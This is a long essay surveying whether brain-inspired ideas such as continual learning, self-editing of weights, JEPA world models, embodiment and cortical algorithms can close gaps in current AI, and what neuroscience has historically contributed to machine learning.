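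*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to giving the model that decision. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a place to run code. They blocked all normal training methods. The model had to work out why it was failing, write new values for some weights, and test the result up to 20 times. In the main experiments, a separate test on reserved problems followed, and the model then chose whether to submit the edit.

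In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another gained about 4 points, and the third made no significant difference. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other as a person's learning does.

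The edits may not have taught the model any mathematics either. Before it was edited, the model sometimes got stuck, and on one problem it repeated one sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. The instructions were to make an edit that would reduce such failures, and after the two successful edits the model finished more of its answers. This is useful, but it repairs a skill the model already had.

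In a second experiment, the researchers took a copy of the model and replaced eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which left the copy almost unable to solve anything. The original model found the fault and wrote new values, and the repaired copy recovered 83% of the original's accuracy on image tasks not used in the repair. The noise was 200 times as large as normal variation among those weights, so it should have been fairly easy to spot. Versions of the model with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters failed at both experiments.

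The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the outlet's automated newsroom, reports that it had found no independent replication by 26 November. The results also come from a single family of models and, apart from the image tests of the repair, concern only mathematics. The article describes an earlier experiment at MIT, in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. There too, the edit stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly, and Astra couldn't improve another small model that rarely did so.

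The table shows where each method came from.

| Method | What changes | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | All weights, with old examples mixed in | In machine learning by 1992; DeepMind also credits memory research |
| Elastic weight consolidation | All weights, important ones least | Long-lasting synapses in mice |
| Continual backpropagation | All weights, with little-used units restarted | Feature-search programs since 1959 |
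| Notes and retrieval | Only the model's input | Databases and text search |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | Linear algebra |
| Sparse memory finetuning | A few memory slots | Machine learning |
| Reinforcement learning | All weights, with a smaller shift in behaviour | A comparison of existing training methods |
| Test-time training | Part of the network, for one document | Machine learning, with human memory as an analogy |
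| Titans | A small memory network | The psychology of surprise and memory |
| Nested Learning | Layers with different speeds | Brain waves |
| Self-editing | Weights the model selects | Machine learning |

Neuroscience has contributed ideas to continual learning, most clearly elastic weight consolidation. But the methods it inspired have not outperformed the others. The most dependable remedy for forgetting is to mix old material with new, and engineers can discover that by watching how a network forgets, without studying the brain.

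### What a brain-like solution would add

Products in 2026 mostly work around the problem. When a chatbot such as Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up earlier conversations in a separate database, much as it would read an attached file. When ChatGPT or Gemini searches the web, it reads the results but does not learn them. In November, Fan and colleagues still described the normal language model as trained once and then frozen, so Douglas's prediction for 2026 doesn't appear to have come true.

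These products already broadly resemble the brain's arrangement. The database stores individual events quickly, like the hippocampus, and the weights hold general knowledge, like the neocortex. If a company later trains its next model on some of its stored conversations and older data, it is doing a slow version of replay. Telling engineers to build two memory systems would therefore not help them much.

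Machine learning researchers would gain more from knowing how the brain chooses what to keep. Most of a working day isn't worth remembering, some of what people say is wrong, and a customer's private details should never reach other customers. A system that trained on everything would absorb all of it. Replay in rats favours rewarding events, which is a useful hint. But researchers can try that rule, and many others, without waiting for more recordings from rats.

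The harder problem is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each experience, and it would remain even if engineers ended catastrophic forgetting. A reader on Astral Codex Ten observed that an assistant learning 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that an employee picks up from five or ten, more than any manager would have the patience to give. Learning on the job therefore depends on sample efficiency as well as memory. The theory of complementary learning systems explains how a brain might keep what it has learned, but gives engineers no method for learning a new skill from five examples.

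## Does general intelligence need a model of the world learned through a body?

Someone moving a sofa into a new flat can often tell, before lifting it, that it won't get round the bend in the stairs unless they stand it on end. They work this out with a world model. Critics of language models tend to conflate the claim that general AI needs a world model with the claim that a system can only acquire a good one the way animals do, by sensing the world and acting in it.

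If a system can build its world model from recordings, engineers can adapt the methods they already use for text. If it needs a body, there would be a strong reason to study animal brains, because animals are the only working examples of how to learn with one.

### The case for predicting in the abstract

Yann LeCun has staked the most on the first claim. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops world models and raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). Three weeks later he said in a lecture at Brown that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In September he said in Paris that they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers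 une intelligence humaine”*, 2026).

LeCun accepts that language models are useful. But according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. This is weak as an argument about the volume of data, since people born blind learn about the world without most of that data. His argument about what a system should predict is better.

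A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it can give every possible next token a probability, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A system that generates the full next frame also has to guess the position of every leaf on a tree, which is unpredictable and rarely matters. In 2022 LeCun proposed a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which instead predicts an abstract description of what comes next and leaves such details out.

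V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his colleagues at Meta released in 2025, learned from video in this way. One network, the encoder, turns a clip into a large set of numbers called a representation. The training program hides parts of the clip, and a second network, the predictor, has to work out the representation of the hidden parts. Training minimises the error

L = |P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

Here x is the clip with parts hidden, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. E′ is a second copy of the encoder, which supplies the correct answer.

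If the encoder gave every clip the same numbers, the predictor would always be right, but the representation would contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, V-JEPA 2 sets the weights of E′ to a running average of the encoder's weights, so training can't directly adjust the outputs of E′ to match the predictions.

For planning, the predictor also needs to take an action as input. A user supplies a picture of the goal, and the program searches for the action *a* that minimises

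|P(E(now), a) − E(goal)|

The robot carries out that action, takes a new picture and plans again. Engineers call this cycle model predictive control.

According to *VJEPA* (2026), LeCun's full proposal also says that a system should predict at several levels and over several timescales. For example, a person making breakfast can decide to boil an egg before making coffee without planning any finger movements. Researchers have only recently begun to show that such hierarchical planning works with a JEPA, and most published results concern a single level.

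### A robot arm with 62 hours of data

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. They gave the predictor the arm's movements but no information about the task or whether an attempt had succeeded. They installed the system on arms of the same type in two labs that do not appear in the training video.

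To choose a movement, the program samples 800 possibilities, predicts the result of each and keeps those with results closest to the goal picture. It then samples 800 more around the best ones, and does ten rounds of this before the arm moves.

The table compares V-JEPA 2 in one of the labs with two other systems, Octo and Cosmos. Octo learned to imitate more than a million recorded robot movements from many sources, then trained further on the full collection that the 62 hours came from. Cosmos, a model from Nvidia, generates video of what will happen next.

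| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only ten attempts, so chance may explain why V-JEPA 2 seems better at moving a cup than at grasping one. But its lead is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

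The comparison with Cosmos is the most relevant to LeCun's argument. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it evaluated only a tenth as many options. Its failures may therefore be partly due to a less thorough search. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites two other studies that support abstract prediction. One found it important for planning physical tasks. The other found that a model's representation contains more information about actions if the model learned by predicting rather than by reconstructing images.

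The arm still needed a lot of help. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. To move a cup, the system needed three pictures: the arm holding the cup, the cup near its destination, and the cup in place. It planned only one movement at a time, of 13 centimetres at most. The final picture alone would not have guided the arm to a cup on the far side of the table, because reaching for the cup doesn't make the scene look more like the goal. Moving a cup took 18 movements, or about five minutes of computation. Early in 2026, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* called the performance of JEPA planners "promising yet still limited".

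V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that a system can learn most of what it needs from video. It trained on about a million hours of ordinary video, or about 16,000 hours for every hour of robot data. It is much weaker evidence that a system can learn as efficiently as a human, because a million hours is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

The design also owes little to neuroscience. Assran and colleagues mention theories that the brain constantly predicts its own input, and these may have helped motivate the work. But model predictive control comes from engineering, and the method for searching through possible movements began as a way to optimise simulations of rare events.

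### Correcting the model during use

V-JEPA 2 stops learning before the arm starts work, much as a language model stops before its release. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), from a group at New York University and AMI Labs that includes LeCun, describes a system that keeps learning while it acts. After each action, the system compares its prediction with what happened, adjusts the last layers of its networks with one small training step, and plans again. If a block slides further than expected, the next plan can allow for it.

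Wang and colleagues tested this in simulations, including one in which a disc has to push a block into position. They trained a model on 1,000 recordings that all used the same shape of block. It succeeded in 28.1% of attempts without adjustments and 60.8% with them. A model trained on 16 times as many recordings succeeded in 43.5% without adjustments. Each adjustment added at most a few hundredths of a second.

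So a learner can save a lot of data by correcting itself as it acts, which supports the second claim to some extent. But the corrections can't make up for what the model never learned. They helped only modestly when the researchers recoloured the block or a fixed shape used as a visual reference, probably because the model relied on colour to tell the two apart.

AdaJEPA also discards its adjustments after every attempt, so it never accumulates experience. *JEPA-TTT* (October 2026) applies the same idea but keeps the adjustments, so that a model can adapt lastingly to a change in how its surroundings behave.

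Wang and colleagues compare their method to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that corrects movements when the body or its surroundings change. They also cite an industrial controller from 1979 that updated its own model of a process while running it. So engineers could have got the idea from their own field.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

A world model also allows a system to practise without acting in the real environment. The video game Minecraft is a demanding test of this because every game takes place in a new, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make better tools and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes.

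The program in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), known as DreamerV3, was the first to learn to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of nonstop play at the game's normal speed of 20 steps a second.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first program to get diamonds from recordings alone. OpenAI's earlier attempt used 100 times as much data and did substantially worse. But Dreamer 4 got diamonds in fewer than one in a hundred games.

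Dreamer 4's world model first learned to predict how the picture changes after each key press and mouse movement. The program then practised inside those predictions, and training strengthened the choices that led to rewards. For example, a good world model predicts that using a wooden pickaxe on iron ore will yield no iron, so the program can learn to make a stone pickaxe first. With this practice, Dreamer 4 did better than programs that only imitated the human players.

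One comparison in the same experiments supports LeCun's view of language models. A program that learned by imitation did better when it started from Dreamer 4's world model than when it started from Gemma 3, a Google language model. Training on Minecraft video evidently provided knowledge that Gemma's training had not. But Gemma 3 is far smaller than the leading language models, and one would expect training on Minecraft to provide more knowledge of Minecraft.

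Other evidence from the Dreamer programs goes against him. They learn partly by reconstructing images, which JEPA avoids. When the researchers switched off parts of DreamerV3's training, it depended more on reconstruction than on the game's rewards. Abstract prediction may be more efficient, but a system can learn a useful world model without it.

The Dreamer programs came out of research on reinforcement learning, where programs have practised inside learned models since at least 1991. Building Dreamer did not require studying how the brain imagines.

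### What a body might add

Dreamer 4 learned from the choices of human players, such as where to dig, so it could only learn about what they had tried. A learner that chooses its own actions can look for the experience it lacks.

Acting can also separate causes from coincidences. Suppose a light comes on whenever someone walks into a room. A video may not show whether the person pressed a switch or set off a motion sensor. A child can find out by walking in with both hands in their pockets. This seems to be the best reason to think a learner has to act, though it would only need to act when recordings leave the cause unclear.

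Anthony Zador, Doris Tsao and other neuroscientists and AI researchers put more weight on evolution. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), they propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must handle the physical world as skilfully as a real one. An artificial squirrel, for instance, would have to leap between branches without falling. They want AI researchers to shift their attention from language and games to the abilities all animals share, which evolution has refined for over 500 million years.

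The squirrel's test is a good test of what AI still lacks, but it doesn't follow that AI has to acquire abilities in the order evolution did. Computers beat the world chess champion long before a robot could reliably clear a table. Similarly, an AI system could fail the squirrel's test completely and still do a lawyer's work.

Human development also gives some reason to doubt that extensive physical activity is necessary. Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, prevents some children from ever crawling or walking, yet they usually develop normal intelligence. They still act on the world by looking around, handling light objects and asking other people to do things. A learner may therefore need some control over its experience but very little movement.

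Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot before turning to brain theory, gives movement a larger role. In his Thousand Brains theory, he proposes that each cortical column, a small unit repeated throughout the neocortex, learns complete models of objects by combining what it senses with where on the object it senses it. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, the first program to use this design, and predicts that the same principles will work "at any level of abstraction".

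Monty learns the shape of a mug somewhat as a person might by touching it with one finger in the dark. As its sensor moves over the surface, a learning module records each feature and its location, such as a rim at the top and a handle halfway down one side. To recognise the mug later, Monty touches one spot, lists the objects and positions that would fit, and moves the sensor to a place that will rule some out. If several modules touch the object at once, they compare their candidates in a kind of vote.

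Storing a new object this way takes few observations and leaves the records of other objects intact. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty learned quickly, kept learning without forgetting, and compared well with deep learning in its use of computation. Advocates of brain-inspired AI are looking for these strengths, and Monty's design comes from a theory of the cortex.

But Monty solves a fairly narrow problem. It recognises household objects and works out which way they are facing, and its developers describe it as a simple, first-generation system. Some of its speed probably comes from a built-in assumption that objects have parts at fixed positions in three-dimensional space. A robot vacuum cleaner can map a flat on its first trip for a similar reason, though its designers did not get the idea from cortical columns. To show that the theory explains general intelligence, Hawkins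 and his colleagues would need to get the same modules to learn something without a shape, such as contract law.

### Intelligence without a body

GPT-6 Astra has no body, but with the right memory software it learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than a typical person. To do this, it almost certainly had to predict the effects of its moves. So a system first trained to predict text can have at least a rough world model of a small puzzle, whether or not anyone designed one into it.

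Astra did have to act to learn the rules, but its actions were only moves in a game. Language models now get similar experience from ordinary office software. A model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever worked. This gives the model much of what a child gets from walking into the room without touching anything. The evidence that general intelligence requires learning by acting is therefore stronger than the evidence that it requires a body.

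Physical work is different, as Patel's robot example showed. Several companies now hope to make up for the shortage of robot data with video, as V-JEPA 2 did. In September 2026 the video company Runway announced Praxis-1, a model that learns first from video and is then trained by robot makers for their own machines. Germanidis, Runway's co-chief executive, says in *Runway*, an essay he co-wrote, that one manufacturer is working to put the model on its robot arms. Runway sponsors the newsletter that published the essay, so this is better evidence of the company's plans than of what robots can do with the model.

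Runway's approach also conflicts with LeCun's, because Runway intends its systems to simulate the pixels themselves. If both produce capable robots, the choice between them will affect cost and speed but not whether general AI is possible.

How much the weakness of robots matters depends on what counts as general AI. LeCun means human-like intelligence, which includes understanding the physical world, but general AI only has to cover nearly all intellectual work. A language model might be able to write software, prove theorems and prepare tax returns without ever understanding a staircase as well as a furniture mover does. LeCun's argument would be much stronger if he could name an important kind of intellectual work that language models keep failing at because they don't understand the physical world. Mechanical design is a plausible candidate, since an engineer has to foresee that a cable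 will catch on a bracket. But a model that also trains on video and practises in a simulator might learn to foresee such problems.

AMI Labs is unlikely to settle the question soon. Its chief executive has said commercial uses of world models could be years away, according to heise online's *World model instead of LLM*. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that a co-founder, Michael Rabbat, more recently said the company was still in its research phase and gave no date for a product. LeCun thinks machines will probably become more intelligent than people eventually, but not within the next three years.

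## What do brain-inspired researchers think is missing, and has neuroscience supplied such things before?

LeCun's remedy for the weaknesses of language models comes mostly from engineering. Other researchers expect the study of brains and minds to supply what is missing, but they disagree about what that is. Their candidates include the wiring animals are born with, the goals that guide animals' learning, the way the cortex learns, and the common sense of infants.

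### Inherited wiring or inherited goals?

Zador and his NeuroAI colleagues emphasise inherited wiring. An animal whose genome builds the right circuits needs little experience to use them. The essay in The Transmitter therefore suggests turning the genomic bottleneck into an algorithm, so that artificial networks would also start with useful circuits.

The essay suggests that neuroscience might also help make AI more energy-efficient and more flexible. It estimates that a conversation with ChatGPT takes at least 100 times as much power as an entire human brain. Neurons save energy by firing rarely and by tolerating noise, and up to 90% of the spikes arriving at a synapse can fail to release any transmitter. Animals show flexibility in balancing goals such as feeding and fleeing, and nobody fully understands how they do it. Both benefits would be valuable, but neither would explain why people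 need less data.

Marblestone agrees that evolution matters but thinks its main contribution may be the brain's loss functions. A loss function measures how badly a network is doing, and training adjusts the network to reduce that measure. In December 2025 he told Patel that AI researchers have neglected these functions. He suspects that evolution gave the brain many specialised ones, which together would form a curriculum. A baby drawn to eyes and voices, for instance, will spend its first years attending to the people it can learn from.

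This would also fit in a small genome. Patel pointed out that a reward function can be a single line of Python, so a thousand of them would take little space.

Marblestone also guesses that any area of the cortex might learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model is trained only to predict the next token from earlier ones. Someone who knows kettles, for example, can expect a whistle when they see steam, picture the steam when they hear the whistle from another room, and infer from a cold kettle that nobody switched it on. A learner may need fewer experiences if each one supports many predictions.

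Patel asked why engineers couldn't get the same result by training a model to fill in gaps anywhere in its data. Marblestone said that might work, but cautioned that a network trained to fill one kind of gap may be unable to fill another, while the brain may be able to choose what to infer when it needs to know. Engineers have tried a modest version of Patel's idea in GPT-BERT, which learned partly by filling in missing words.

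### How could a genome specify a reward for something the animal hasn't learned yet?

Inherited goals are hard to explain. A genome can't make a brain fear spiders by specifying which neurons represent them, because the brain hasn't yet learned what a spider is and nobody could predict which neurons it will use. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in an earlier interview that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires.

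Marblestone's answer comes from Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into two parts in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised in 2026). The learning subsystem, over 90% of the brain, learns from scratch and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it as a fairly fixed set of rules that evolution "hand-coded". Marblestone explained to Patel how the two could produce a fear of spiders:

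1. The steering subsystem has its own crude visual system. The genome can wire it to detect anything small and dark that moves quickly towards the body.
2. The detector triggers a flinch, which counts as a negative reward.
3. Meanwhile, the cortex learns a world model from ordinary experience. Some of its neurons come to represent spiders, and they respond to the sight of a spider, a picture of one or the word.
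4. The genome also wires a group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, to receive signals from the cortex and predict the flinch just before it happens. Each time they are wrong, their connections change.
5. After some encounters, the spider neurons have a strong connection to this predictor. If a friend says "There's a spider on your back", the predictor responds, although the detector has seen nothing.

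A small calculation shows how the predictor could find the right neurons. Suppose a child meets a spider in a shed and flinches. The predictor's connections from "spider" and "shed" both start at 0, so it predicts no flinch. If each active connection changes by half the error, which is 1 here, both rise to 0.5. On the next visit there is no spider. The prediction is a flinch of strength 0.5, but the child doesn't flinch, so the "shed" connection falls to 0.25. With more visits of both kinds, the "spider" connection approaches 1 and the "shed" connection approaches 0.

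The genome therefore has to specify only a detector, a response, and where the predictor gets its input. Marblestone thinks social feelings could work the same way. He imagined his embarrassment if LeCun heard him misdescribe LeCun's theory on the podcast. Evolution could supply crude cues to friendliness and status, and predictors trained on those cues could attach shame to a situation that no ancestor faced.

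As evidence, Marblestone cites surveys of the mouse brain by Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and others, who classified cells by the genes they use. They found many more specialised types in the steering regions than in the cortex. That fits the theory, because innate circuits probably need distinct cells that can recognise their intended partners, whereas an area that learns can repeat the same few types. In fruit flies, separate dopamine signals train separate groups of neurons to predict food or harm, and these groups resemble the predictors the theory proposes. But the hypothalamus also regulates hormones, thirst and body temperature, so it might need many types of cell even if Byrnes were wrong.

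The theory explains how an animal comes to want or fear things it has learned about. It is much less clear how it explains the speed at which people learn skills. A trainee may study tax law carefully because she wants her manager's respect, but her motive doesn't explain how she learns the work from a few cases.

### One algorithm on one graphics card

Byrnes attributes human intelligence mainly to the cortex's learning algorithm. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units that start with random connections and all learn in roughly the same way. The genome is too small to hold a complicated learning algorithm, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with this one design, unmodified, people invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to survival on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence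 has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack and nobody has found.

His guess that one gaming graphics card could train and run such an algorithm rests on a calculation in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023). The brain's 100 trillion synapses each carry between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, or 10^13 to 10^14 in total. If a computer needs one operation per signal, it must perform at most 10^14 operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, then the best graphics card for gaming PCs, performs 8.3 × 10^13.

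Byrnes thinks this estimate is too high. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it needs vastly more to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, a program that used the brain's method directly could ignore most of what brain cells do. He would therefore divide the estimate by perhaps 100, though he admits he offers no justification for that number. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one such card could run a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed.

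Byrnes's claim about training depends heavily on that factor of 100. He estimates that turning a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. Twenty years at 10^14 operations a second comes to 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1/600 of the computation used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. But a single RTX 4090 would need 24 years to perform them, or about three months with the hundredfold reduction.

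Memory may be another obstacle. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on the card. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books, he became comfortable only with a limit of 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card's 24. He did not change his overall estimate. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, thinks training would take about 1,000 cards because of memory. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also objects that the brain's signals are sparse. Few synapses are active at any moment, but graphics cards are most efficient when they multiply large, full blocks of numbers.

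The larger uncertainty is whether anyone can find the algorithm. According to Byrnes, dozens of theories of the cortex's layers contradict each other, and the simulations based on them are toys. He argues that a simple, valuable algorithm could still be undiscovered, because simple inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes arrive long after they become possible, and a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. These examples make his claim plausible, but they aren't evidence that neuroscientists are close to finding the algorithm.

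### Starting with what infants know

Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks AI learns in the wrong order. "Today's AI can start very dumb and become very smart," he says in *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025). People are intelligent at simple things from the start and build on them. He wants machines to begin with basic models of the world, including how objects behave and what people are trying to do, and learn language later. His plan, which he calls "a new computing stack", would combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, probability calculations and experience of acting in the world.

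A learner that assumes other people have goals can get a lot out of one observation. Suppose a cartoon figure ignores a blue ball at its feet and climbs a hill to reach a red one. The learner can use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a model that represents goals starts with equal odds that the figure prefers red or blue. It gives the climb a 90% chance if the figure prefers red and a 10% chance if the figure prefers blue. After one climb, the chance that the figure prefers red is 90%. A network with no concept of goals would need many examples to learn that the climb indicates a preference.

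Vikash Mansinghka, a colleague of Tenenbaum's, led a team that used this method, called Bayesian inverse planning, in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Their program also used a neural network designed to model other minds, and succeeded on 98% of the tasks, which were based on infant development. Its designers chose assumptions that suited the tests, as did the designers of EMPA, the program that learned video games almost as fast as people do. Tenenbaum says there is still a long way to go.

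Children also choose what to learn from. Rebecca Saxe described a study that used parents' computers to track the gaze of 144 babies as they watched cartoon animals. The babies looked longer at new animals than at familiar ones, in a pattern that matched a mathematical model of efficient exploration. Attending to what is new is one way to learn from less data, and it fits Marblestone's idea that evolution gave the brain goals that guide learning.

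Evidence like this comes from watching children, so engineers could use it without knowing anything about neurons. Brain scans contribute less to the argument. Ev Fedorenko, also at MIT, finds that the brain's language areas show little activity while people do mathematics, read computer code or solve Sudoku puzzles. People evidently do much of their thinking outside the language system, but a machine might still learn to reason from language, and current models do so to a considerable degree.

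### Copying from recordings

The start-up Netholabs takes a more direct approach. It plans to record the brain activity and behaviour of living animals in detail and train what it says will be the world's largest neural foundation models on the recordings. The company wants to build general intelligence "at biological efficiency" and blames current AI's weaknesses on poor sample efficiency, spatial reasoning and control of movement.

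Brain recordings might help because they contain more information than behaviour does. A video of a mouse jumping across a gap shows only that it jumped. Its brain activity might also reveal that it considered another route, or how far it expected to land. A model trained to reproduce that activity would get more information from each jump, much as a small language model does when it learns from a larger one's probabilities.

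But the activity of a trained brain may show what the animal has learned but not how it learned so quickly. A model could copy that knowledge and still need enormous amounts of data to learn each new skill. Netholabs's statement gives no experimental results.

### Where the proposals conflict

The table lists a result that would support each proposal.

| What is missing | A finding that would support it |
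|---|---|
| Inherited wiring (Zador) | Networks that start with compressed, inherited circuits learn unfamiliar tasks from much less data |
| Specialised goals (Marblestone) | A staged set of goals greatly reduces the data an otherwise ordinary network needs |
| The cortex's algorithm (Byrnes) | A simulated theory of the cortex learns several unrelated skills from as little data as a person |
| Infant common sense (Tenenbaum) | A machine that starts with simple physics and psychology keeps up with toddlers outside tests designed for it |
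| Recorded brain activity (Netholabs) | A model trained on behaviour and brain recordings learns new tasks faster than one trained on the behaviour alone |

Shuvaev and colleagues tried the first kind of test on small networks, and inherited weights mostly did not help them learn new things faster.

Marblestone and Byrnes share a picture of the brain but disagree about whether its reward functions or its cortex matter more for learning. The subtitle of Patel's interview with Marblestone calls reward functions the brain's "secret sauce", while Byrnes uses the same phrase for the cortex. Marblestone thinks a mouse's cortex is much like a person's, and leans towards the view that social instincts made a larger cortex worth having. A child who wants to learn from its elders can make better use of a powerful learning system than an animal that has to discover everything alone.

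But Marblestone also conceded to Patel, drawing on Byrnes's ideas, that a system probably needs only a few drives, such as curiosity, to become highly capable, and many more to develop human-like social instincts and ethics. He noted that language models learned language without any instinct for eye contact. This weakens the case for reward functions, because the steering subsystem may be more useful for making AI behave well than for making it learn efficiently.

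Byrnes and Zador disagree about how much of the brain starts out with useful wiring. The surveys of cell types give Byrnes some support, because they suggest that most of the elaborate inherited circuitry lies outside the cortex. The infant abilities that Tenenbaum describes are harder for Byrnes to explain. If babies understand objects and goals very early, then either a cortex that starts from scratch must learn this within months, or the steering subsystem must supply it. Knowing which is true would help engineers decide how much to build into AI systems.

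### What has neuroscience contributed to AI?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, trained as a neuroscientist. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argued that few of the vast number of possible designs for general AI would work, and that it makes sense to study the human brain because it is the only proof that such an intelligence is possible. The paper credited neuroscience with many contributions, including neural networks themselves, convolution, temporal-difference learning, attention, experience replay and elastic weight consolidation. It predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable".

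The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman came to a different conclusion about this history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024). He argues that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely, and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to the study of the brain.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hassabis and colleagues count psychology as neuroscience, and they want general principles rather than biological detail. On those terms, the artificial neuron counts as a contribution from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simple units that could compute logical functions. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that their scheme is "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems are wired. But modern AI still uses the basic idea that a network stores information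 in the strength of its connections. Three later examples show more clearly what biology contributed.

#### Convolution

Convolutional networks dominated image recognition in the 2010s. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that certain cells in the visual cortex each respond to light in one small part of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima based a layered network on their findings in 1980. LeCun and colleagues trained a practical version to read handwritten digits in 1989.

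These networks need relatively few weights because they look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 100 million weights. A convolutional layer instead slides one small filter, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, across the whole image. The filter has nine weights, and if it learns to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect the same kind of edge anywhere else.

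Gershman points out that Hubel and Wiesel's data contradict this assumption. The regions the cells responded to differed in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, so they were not copies of one another. Byrnes notes that the brain can't share weights in this way, and each small patch of visual cortex presumably has to learn to detect edges for itself. The local filters and layers came from biology, but weight sharing, which greatly reduced the number of weights, departed from it.

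AI then influenced neuroscience. Marblestone told Patel that convolutional networks, even ones trained on pictures of cats, predict activity in the visual system better than neuroscientists' other models do. The networks still leave a lot unexplained. Gershman cites a study in which recent models of early visual areas did only slightly better than an untrained model.

#### Temporal-difference learning

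A program that learns from reward often has to wait a long time to find out whether a move was good. Temporal-difference learning lets it learn sooner, from changes in its own predictions. If V is the amount of reward it expects after a signal, the basic rule for a tone followed by a light is

V(tone) ← V(tone) + a × [reward + V(light) − V(tone)]

where *a* sets the speed of learning. Suppose an animal has learned that a light means food, so V(light) is 1. It then hears a new tone followed by the light, but gets no food. If *a* is 0.1, V(tone) rises from 0 to 0.1. The tone has gained value although food never followed it. Psychologists had seen this effect, called second-order conditioning, in real animals, and Hassabis and colleagues treat such research as the origin of the method.

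Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed temporal-difference learning, did take a close interest in animal learning. Gershman compares their accounts of conditioning from 1981 and 1990. Both rely on largely the same experiments, but only the later one uses temporal-difference learning. In between, they had worked out what problem a learner faces when rewards come late. If the animal data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, they could have found it in 1981.

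The brain evidence came later still, in the 1990s, when neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons seem to signal the difference between expected and actual reward, much as the rule requires. Marblestone thinks this finding is partly why DeepMind pursued the method, so neuroscience may have helped engineers choose a good idea they already had.

#### Attention

People look at a scene one part at a time, in a series of glances. According to Hassabis and colleagues, this inspired image-recognition networks that did the same, and related mechanisms later let translation programs choose which information in memory to use. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took the idea much further in 2017.

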